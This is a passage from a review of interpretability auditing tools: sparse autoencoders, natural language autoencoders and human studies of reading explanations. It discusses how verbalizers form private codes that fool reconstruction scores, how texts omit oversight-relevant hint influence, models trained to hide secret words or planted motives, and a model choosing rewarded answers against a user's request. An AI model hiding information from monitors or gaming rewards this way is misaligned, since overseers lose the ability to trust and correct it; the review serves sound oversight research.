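Later layers did better because their reconstructions were closer to the original at the start and the remaining layers amplified the errors less. In one example, the model had to complete an argument that a violinist is "not completely" silent. With an SAE at layer 24, it still predicted "silent", but with an SAE at layer 12, it predicted an exclamation mark. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2, so auditors can't assume that late layers are always safer.

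A failed test is a useful warning, although it may partly reflect the test's rule of keeping only the 64 strongest features, which may not match how the SAE was trained. A pass is much less informative, since the SAE at layer 20 can pass even though it changes the model's top prediction almost two thirds of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also note that the certificate covers only prediction error, not whether the features are labeled correctly.

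A stricter pass mark wouldn't help with rare behavior, because the certificate is an average too. An SAE that completely lost a rule affecting one text in 100,000 would raise the reconstruction gap by at most about 0.00017 bits.

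## Experiments on explanations written in plain text

An SAE's features are hard to use until someone has labeled them. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need labels because their output is already prose. Anthropic introduced them in May 2026. Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently developed a similar method, which appeared in March as *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

Nobody can grade an NLA's text directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Anthropic therefore rewards text that helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation. An auditor needs to know whether this reward also produces text that is true, readable and useful.

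### How an NLA learns to write

The verbalizer generates the text from a fixed prompt that contains the activation and an instruction to describe it. The reconstructor keeps only the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It takes the text as input, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Unmodified copies of the model under study can't do these jobs. The verbalizer has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The last feature had to describe the very end of the passage. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries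 from the activation at the cut-off, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Claude was given the passages but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained. Training on them gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then takes over. The verbalizer writes several candidate texts for each activation, and each text earns a reward for low reconstruction error:

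$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text and $\hat{h}(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. Training makes the better candidates more likely, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new texts. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from how it wrote after the warm start.

FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training added about the same amount. The final NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

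The NLA is a compressor because its text is limited to just under 500 tokens. The training passages can be longer than that, so the verbalizer can't always copy everything the model has read, although it sometimes quotes whole sentences. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, each token takes at most 15.6 bits to name, so 500 tokens take at most about 7,800 bits. An activation with 5,000 entries would take 35,000 bits at seven bits per entry.

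However, the reward does not favor shorter texts within the length limit. Ayonrinde and colleagues look for the shortest message for a fixed allowable SAE error, whereas training an NLA minimizes the error for a fixed maximum length.

### What improves during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five kinds of question with known answers. The texts became more informative as FVE rose, but some of the gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. That NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. This comparison is weak evidence because the three target models differ in many ways, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't use FVE to compare NLAs for different models.

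Writing quality fell steadily, and the rate of false claims about the source text stayed high and roughly flat. A language model judged 64% of the final Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about general themes to be correct, but only 24% of its claims about specific details. The false claims were usually still related to the passage.

The reconstructor is partly sensitive to whether claims are true. Deleting a true claim from a text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims. Repetition was a more practical guide, because claims that recurred in the texts for several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

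The researchers also tested whether the verbalizer had learned to encode hidden information in its choice of words or the order of its points. Rewriting the text should destroy such information. They paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French, but FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

FVE dropped much more when they rewrote the texts to be coherent. The rewriting removed contradictory claims, so the drop doesn't prove that there was a code. It does suggest that contradictions can help the reconstructor. For example, if the activation only narrows a name down to two possibilities, a text that gives both may read worse but lead to a better reconstruction than one that picks the wrong name.

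Some early runs had no warm start, and their texts became garbled while FVE rose. The texts were short and increasingly accurate by the reconstructor's measure, but no person could have used them. The warm start and the penalty for drifting keep the text readable, which the reward alone does not require. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough training, their current NLAs would probably also develop hidden codes.

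A small change to the reward can affect readability. The verbalizer's reward had used the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered some other scores, but it made the texts much better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to describe the passage more or less truthfully. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites an experiment that tested training without this advantage. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had an ordinary warm start. For the other's warm start, they asked Claude to write statements that were related to the passage but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from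 Portuguese fishing villages.

A language model then checked the claims in the finished texts against the passages. It counted a claim as plausible if the claim was true of the passage, since nobody could check whether it was true of the network's computation.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
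| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false start lowered FVE considerably at first, but reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the difference. The texts still differed in truthfulness, with one finished NLA making plausible claims about ten times as often as the other. In the ordinary NLA, most of the plausible claims disappeared during the training that improved its FVE.

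Two things probably explain why false text can work so well. First, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when everything else was false, and that word matters a lot for the reconstruction. Second, the false statements may have followed a pattern. If passages about exercise reliably lead to false statements about rehabilitation manuals, the reconstructor can learn that "rehabilitation manual" means exercise.

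Training did remove content that was useless for reconstruction. In another run, the researchers added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to all of Claude's descriptions. It disappeared within about the first 100 of 780 training steps. A sentence that appears in every description takes up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. False statements that vary with the activation can still help reconstruction, so training doesn't discourage them.

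This experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training setup for that model. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 are far more accurate, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to large models. The nearly equal FVE scores still show that a high score doesn't guarantee true text.

### When confabulation rises with fidelity

Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's training method on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used a language model in three roles to evaluate the NLA's texts. As a reader, it received only the text and answered questions about the source passage or what the open model would do next. As a fact-checker, it also received the passage and marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. As an editor, it received only the text and counted unclear, repetitive or contradictory statements.

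The explanations became more useful as training went on. To make sure that the reader wasn't relying on the general topic, the researchers paired similar passages with different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" The reader could do no better than a coin toss without an explanation. With the right explanation, the typical probability it assigned to the correct answer rose from about 60–67% after the warm start to 68–82% late in training.

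The texts also became less reliable. FVE correlated with an index of confabulation and writing defects at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index gives equal weight to growth in unsupported or contradicted claims and growth in writing defects, so these correlations don't measure confabulation alone. They also come from following each NLA through training, where any two quantities that rise will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

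Anthropic's published NLAs for four open models show the same combination. Readers who saw only the explanations could classify the source passage correctly 79–86% of the time and pick its real continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time, but the fact-checker found no support for 76–93% of the explanations' claims.

For example, one source passage gives the real name of a singer with the stage name Jonn Hart. The NLA's text gives three different real names, all wrong. It would mislead a reader who needs the name, but a reader who only wants to know what the passage is about could still correctly conclude that it gives a person's real name.

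Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate of false claims, whereas Lek and colleagues found that confabulation increased. The confabulation index accounts for part of the disagreement because it includes writing defects, which Anthropic also found getting worse. But unsupported claims, or the share of the text they took up, also increased by as much as 11 percentage points.

The two teams may also have counted different things. Anthropic measured claims that are verifiably false, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the passage neither supports nor contradicts. A verbalizer that adds more and more invented detail could increase Lek and colleagues' count without changing Anthropic's.

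Differences between the models seem at least as important. Anthropic studied Claude models, and the reruns used much smaller ones. In the experiment with false descriptions, plausibility also fell in an ordinary NLA for a small model, even though that experiment used a different judge. The reruns also used a different model to write the warm-start summaries and limited the text to 150 tokens. Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear whether confabulation would rise in a larger model with more training.

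### Information that squared error can't reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. They imagine an activation that points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The reconstructor has to name a single direction of length 1, and its score is the squared distance from the true one. The best it can achieve on average is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the directions that are still possible after reading the text $z$. If the text says only that the direction is horizontal, right and left remain. Their average is zero, so the best possible error is 2, the same as with no text at all. The verbalizer has ruled out half the possibilities and earned nothing for it.

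A comparison with other texts makes the problem clearer:

| Text | Directions left | Information in the text | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0 bits | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 1 bit | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | 2 bits | 0 |

If an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, "horizontal" and "right or up" contain equal amounts of information, because each rules out two directions. But only "right or up" improves the reconstruction, because it moves the average guess closer to the activation. Squared error therefore doesn't measure everything a text rules out.

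In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is right, or (1, 0), and noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5). Without a text, the reconstructor should assign a probability of about 51% to right and about 44% to up, so its best estimate lies between them, with a squared error of about 0.44. If the text says "horizontal", that rules out up and raises the probability of right to about 96%. The error falls to about 0.01, so the text now earns a reward.

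Flow-NLA adds up these errors over many levels of noise, from copies that are almost pure noise to copies that are almost clean. In the example with four directions, the reward for "horizontal" is then on average about one bit higher than the reward for no text, which matches the one bit of information the word contains. The reward is therefore closer to description length than to squared error.

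| Model and method | Correct classifications | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma, ordinary NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, ordinary NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

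The Flow-NLAs were about as useful as the ordinary ones for classification, and their explanations contained fewer writing defects and unsupported claims. They were slightly worse at predicting the behavior of Qwen and Apertus, and slightly better at predicting Gemma's. Changing what counts as good reconstruction can therefore improve the text without making it much less useful.

Still, most of the claims remained unsupported. The new reward also doesn't measure whether claims match the source, so a false statement can still earn a reward if it helps remove noise. Lek and colleagues also changed other training details to stabilize the method, and they warn that the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

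### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't verify an explanation at all, even with a better measure of it. In their hypothetical example, an NLA text describes an activation as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first description identifies the activation, while the second is a claim about what the activation does.

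The reconstructor may need only the identifying part of the explanation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the activation and observing the model's behavior.

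Šekrst and Geld interpret Anthropic's deletion test in the same way. False claims related to the passage help the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness instead of truth. All the claims in that test were also about the passage, so the test provides no evidence about claims that describe the model's computation.

The best counterevidence comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the texts. In one, Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the NLA's text to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited text, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

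In another experiment, a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text and used the same method, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edited word doesn't name any particular number, so the result seems to support the text's explanation of why the model chose even ones.

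Šekrst and Geld reply that the added difference contains the meaning of the edit, and that the model may be responding as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers bring a penalty. In that case, the experiment would show that the activation can influence the choice, but not that it originally contained a belief about rewards. They also point out that the evidence in both experiments came from the model's behavior, not from the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for a misleading word that led to the same activation. Their point about the score is convincing. But the experiments show that an NLA makes such tests much easier to set up, and Šekrst and Geld recommend using it this way.

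Denamganaï gives a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose that an NLA always swaps "Paris" and "Rome" in its text, and that the reconstructor swaps them back before it processes the text. Every reconstruction stays the same, and so does its score, but a person who reads the text normally will be wrong about both cities. Therefore, no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly.

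The proof shows what could happen, so Denamganaï also tested how much readers can learn from real NLAs. The test used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short, true account and several false ones that differed in only one or two claims. A reader ranked the accounts after seeing the NLA's text. A gain of 0% meant the reader did no better than with text from the wrong conversation, and 100% meant a perfect ranking.

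Readers were good at matching a text to its conversation, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen, but much worse at picking the true account over similar false ones. A language model that read the NLA's text had a gain of 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation. This is close to what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the texts identify the activation much better than they support specific claims about it.

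The weakness was not unique to NLAs. Denamganaï also tested an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, which had a gain of 19%. The logit lens, which lists the words an activation would predict if it came from the last layer, had a gain of at most 7%.

An auditor who has the conversation doesn't need an NLA to find out what it contains. Denamganaï therefore included a question that the conversation can't answer. The model took a multiple-choice test with hints in its prompts, and the reader had to judge whether it would have answered differently without them. The correct judgment was determined by running the model again without the hint. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little about its influence from them. The texts had therefore left out information relevant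 to oversight.

NLAs can still recover some hidden information. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Subtracting probably helps because it removes much of what the two models have in common. The result is impressive because nobody had told the NLA what to look for, but naming a word also only identifies what an activation contains. A claim about how the model uses the word would need a further test.

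Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating NLA texts as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that no such check exists for the cases that matter most, such as hidden goals or a model's belief that someone is testing it. This seems too pessimistic about hidden goals. If a text suggests that a model gives bad medical advice to please its graders, an auditor can ask the model for medical advice and vary what it is told about the graders. In an auditing game, NLAs helped an AI agent uncover a planted motive of this kind. The objection is stronger for beliefs that may not affect behavior, because if they don't, no output would show whether the text was right.

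Šekrst and Geld suggest separating the identifying part of each text from the claims about what the activation does, and marking those claims as untested until someone changes the activation and finds the predicted effect. They would also publish the rate of false claims about the source text, and assume that claims about the model's computation are wrong at least as often.

### Training the model so that its states can be checked

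Dingeto tested how much reconstruction depends on specific claims by changing them one at a time. On Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the texts had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a specific claim with a false alternative noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. The test is not very sensitive, so the true figure is probably higher. But other changes also suggest that a text's general meaning accounts for most of its score. Paraphrasing a text preserved 89% of the score, while hiding the words that carried its content left only 4%.

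Many of the details may not be in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the general topic. If details are missing, a verbalizer that has learned to write names and quotations will have to invent some of them.

Dingeto also found a failure that paraphrasing would probably miss. In an artificial setting, small models read stories with a known person, place and object. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the NLA's text put her at a market with a mirror. Changing these false words made the reconstruction worse, because the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which "mirror" stood for something else. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a mirror, so the reconstructor could still use the code.

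Such codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training. Dingeto detected them with a separately trained reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's texts. For the parts of the story affected by a code, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true words kept their effect. Denamganaï used a similar test on two published NLAs and found signs of private conventions for Gemma but not for Qwen. Auditors could reasonably require this test before relying on an NLA.

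Attempts to fix the NLA itself did not work. When Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on, the verbalizer learned to raise its score by merging and rearranging its sentences, but an independent test showed no gain. Making the model's activations more like their reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that probes could previously read.

Dingeto therefore proposes changing the model under study. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one of the model's layers during training. Each predictor has to read some chosen content from the activation, such as whether a particular word occurred recently. The model's training loss becomes

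$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$ is the error of the added predictors and $w$ is the weight on that error. The model thus learns to store the chosen content in a form that a simple probe can read. An auditor then trains new probes to check it, since the original predictors may have adapted to the model.

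In the artificial stories, the chosen details became perfectly readable and the private codes disappeared. Newly trained NLAs stated the details correctly almost every time. Dingeto then tried the method on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words. The table compares the resulting model with one that had the same extra training without the added predictors. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random true case than to a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

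| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detecting the chosen words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| True statements about words by a new NLA | 6% | 44% |
| Probe telling true NLA claims from false ones (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| The same after deliberate deception (AUC) | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Probe for words outside the chosen list (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.66 |

To test deliberate deception, Dingeto replaced a true word in the NLA's text with whichever false word lowered the reconstruction score the least. This avoided about 87% of the drop that a random false word would have caused, so the score was nearly useless for detecting the deception. The probe reads the activation, so editing the text couldn't affect its result. But the probe worked well only if the model had learned to store the word clearly.

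The NLA's statements were still wrong more than half the time, even though a probe could read the same content almost perfectly. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth did not make the statements as accurate as the probe. Chalnev had also found that probes always did better than text at classification, because putting an activation into words loses so much information.

For 64 words, the increase in the model's prediction error was too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, it was considerable, at 0.14 to 0.20 nats (0.20 to 0.29 bits) per token. When Dingeto continued training without the added predictors, most of the benefit was gone within 250 steps, but using them at every tenth step preserved most of it.

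Like a probe, RECAP requires someone to decide in advance what it should cover, and it made no difference for words outside the list. Only the developer can apply it, because it changes how the model is trained. It also shows only that a model stores the chosen content, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activation at the layer in question, the model's behavior hardly changed. A model could therefore keep an accurate, readable record of that content while making its decisions elsewhere.

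## People and language models as readers of explanations

An auditor who has a feature list or an NLA's text still has to draw the right conclusion from it. Researchers studied how people do this long before either tool existed, mostly with explanations of much simpler things.

### Preferring a single cause

People like explanations with few causes, sometimes even when those explanations are less likely to be true. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that causes both symptoms, or two diseases that each cause one. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

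This is reasonable without more information, since having one disease is usually more likely than having two. In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 250 and 220 had the other two diseases. If those two are independent, about 73 aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is more likely. Yet 61% of the students chose the single disease, and 39% still did in a version where the odds were ten to one against it. The students took the frequencies into account, but chose as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely.

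The choice may also have distorted what they remembered. In a third experiment, students watched test results for 75 aliens per disease, chose an explanation and then estimated how common each disease was. When the odds were two to one against the single disease, students who had chosen it estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it. The others estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%.

Stating the missing number mostly solved the problem. When Lombrozo told students that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% chose the single disease.

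Auditors know more about their subject than these students did, but they rarely have that number. Suppose a model fails a safety test and also gives a strange answer about its training. Either a hidden goal or two unrelated flaws would explain both, but nobody knows how often models have both flaws. A preference for one cause could therefore lead to a false alarm as easily as to a missed problem. The preference also depends on how the causes are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a later study of 544 adults, the preference was strongest for two independent effects, as in the alien's case. It was weaker when one cause competed with two joint causes of a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation.

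### New concepts and reading time

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. The explanations were sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, along the lines of "if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, dairy or vegetables". Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether a change in the circumstances would change it. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analyzed results from 52 to 70 in each of six experiments, after excluding the many who failed the practice questions.

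| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both food and medicine. The effects of length were significant for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either.

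Participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. Naming recurring patterns is one of the main ways to shorten a code, so an explanation with a shorter description length may be slower to use. But each name appeared only twice after its definition, so participants had little chance to learn it. An auditor who saw the same feature labels every day would presumably learn them.

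For SAEs too, the number of bits in an explanation can be a poor guide to reading time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the conciseness of an SAE's explanation by the bits needed for the features, but a person reads the features' labels. The GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features needs about 1,400 bits per token. If each label has ten words, a person would have to read 650 words for one token. At six seconds per unfamiliar concept, the labels would add more than six minutes. This is a rough guess, because Lage and colleagues tested no more than five concepts at a time.

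None of the changes to the explanations significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations slowed them down instead. An auditor with thousands of transcripts may not have the extra time.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether an explanation that helps people predict a model also helps them notice its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, nearly all of them with help from a model. The model's predictions were practically the same for everyone, but it used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-fact formula was simple enough to work out by hand: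 $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, adjusted by a fixed amount.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's output, and those who saw the long one were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model adds $1.05 million for the bathrooms no matter how few bedrooms there are, so its price was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The number of facts in the formula seemed to make little difference. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

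Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. People who had just worked out the model's high prediction might also have kept their own estimates close to it. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they knew about the model, and the disadvantage of seeing a formula disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to predict the model's output, but people who saw the formula still corrected the model less, which suggests that anchoring on their own prediction of its output was not the whole cause. When a message in red pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the difference was no longer significant.

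The formula was short, easy to use and a completely accurate account of the model, but seeing it made people worse at catching the error. This seriously undermines the idea that an easy explanation is a safe one. The problem may be smaller for auditors, who look for errors on purpose. The researchers, who were experts looking for a failure, designed the unusual apartments by reading the formula and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms.

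An auditor's task is also harder because a deceptive model may have no single suspicious number, whereas nobody had tried to hide the model's weight on bathrooms. And someone can only warn about unusual inputs if they know which ones are unusual, but the trigger for a hidden behavior may look ordinary.

### Reading what language models write

Recent studies have asked people to read explanations that language models wrote about themselves. Like an NLA's text, these explanations are fluent prose that may be wrong, though they are not readings of activations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw its answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car.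 They made these predictions with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. On variations that reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, which is still below chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Some were persuasive but irrelevant. For example, one compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, which led a reader to predict incorrectly that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

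Language models gained much more from the same kind of explanation, an average of about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this difference may be because the models could decline to answer for lack of information, while people always had to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it would have been a poor substitute for them.

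Explanations don't always help stronger readers. Karvonen and colleagues gave five language models explanations that other models had written about their own behavior. Before the models that wrote them had extra training, the explanations didn't help the readers. Afterwards, they helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often false.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can follow the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Two models solved simple math problems. The researchers deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether this changed a later sentence. For each of 50 questions, 80 people had to say which of four earlier sentences changed the later one when deleted.

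People chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A background in science or mathematics, experience with AI, and spending longer on a question made no difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time. Agreement between two auditors is therefore weak evidence that they have understood a model's reasoning.

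The test may make people look like worse readers than they are. In one question, the model's sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct answer was the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the remark changed what the model wrote next, but the distance came from the problem itself. The test may count a sentence as having no influence if it repeats a fact from the problem, because the model can still get the fact from the problem after the sentence is deleted. Some readers may therefore have correctly identified where the information came from without predicting what a deletion would change. The result still matters for auditors, who often want to know what would change a model's behavior.

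Experiments with SAEs and human readers are closer to an audit. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants in two-hour sessions trained with an SAE tool, then had 30 minutes to freely explore how its features related to a news classifier's errors. This is a good way to learn how people work with features, but it doesn't measure how many errors they would have found without the features.

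### Language models in place of readers

Interpretability scores for SAEs usually come from a language model that labels a feature and then predicts from the label which new texts activate it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied this test to single neurons, with 20 new texts for each. Half the texts activated the neuron, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Sparse networks score higher on the test. A network in which only a few neurons could be active scored 0.866, while an ordinary network that predicted text equally well scored 0.605. An ordinary network of the same width scored 0.667, so having more neurons doesn't explain the difference.

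A high score may still make a label look more useful than it is. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about Paris, which make up one in 10,000 texts, and its label is "European cities". If 1% of other texts are about European cities, a reader can use the label to sort ten active and ten silent texts almost perfectly. But an auditor who used it to search 10,000 ordinary texts would find about 101 matches, and only one would activate the feature.

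Language models seem to agree with people on this sorting task. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the process for 30 features, and GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of 40 feature interpretations. One agreed with an automated score about which were good enough in 38 cases, and the other in 37. The 60% agreement that Hong and Roth found was on a much harder task, predicting another model's answers. An automated score may therefore be a fair substitute for testing whether people understand a label, but not for testing whether they can predict a model's answers.

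A label can also be easy to understand without showing anything the network learned. Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model itself in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they replaced each token's representation with new random numbers every time the token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

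For each SAE, they scored the labels of 100 features. In their main test, called fuzzing, a language model is given texts with some words marked and judges from the label whether the marked words activate the feature. In detection, an easier test, the model judges only which texts activate the feature. In simulation, an older method, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token, and its predictions are compared with the real values, but this takes much more computation.

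The fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random models in many settings, especially for the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too. A random network can't have learned about deception or economics, but it still has features that respond consistently to words, which makes them easy to label and predict. For example, one feature in an untrained model was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents.

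Heap and colleagues could tell the models apart by measuring how a feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy $H$ of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but it generally stayed low in random models.

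The random models' features also tended to get lower label scores when their activity was spread over more tokens. The tendency was weaker in trained models, where some features had widely spread activity and high scores. But an auditor who chose an SAE by its average label score could end up with many features for single words and few for anything like deception. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average scores can't establish what SAEs have learned from trained models, not that SAEs have learned nothing from them.

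### Labels from selected examples

A label can also mislead its reader because it usually comes from the texts where a feature is strongest, which may differ from those where it is weakly active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that interpretability scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture that included the strongest ones, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

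In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates and described historical events, and the sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing label that did not fit the top sentences from the other two.

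The researchers examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated a neuron and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. The annotators were therefore seeing real similarities between the sentences, but these were not evidence that the neuron represented a concept.

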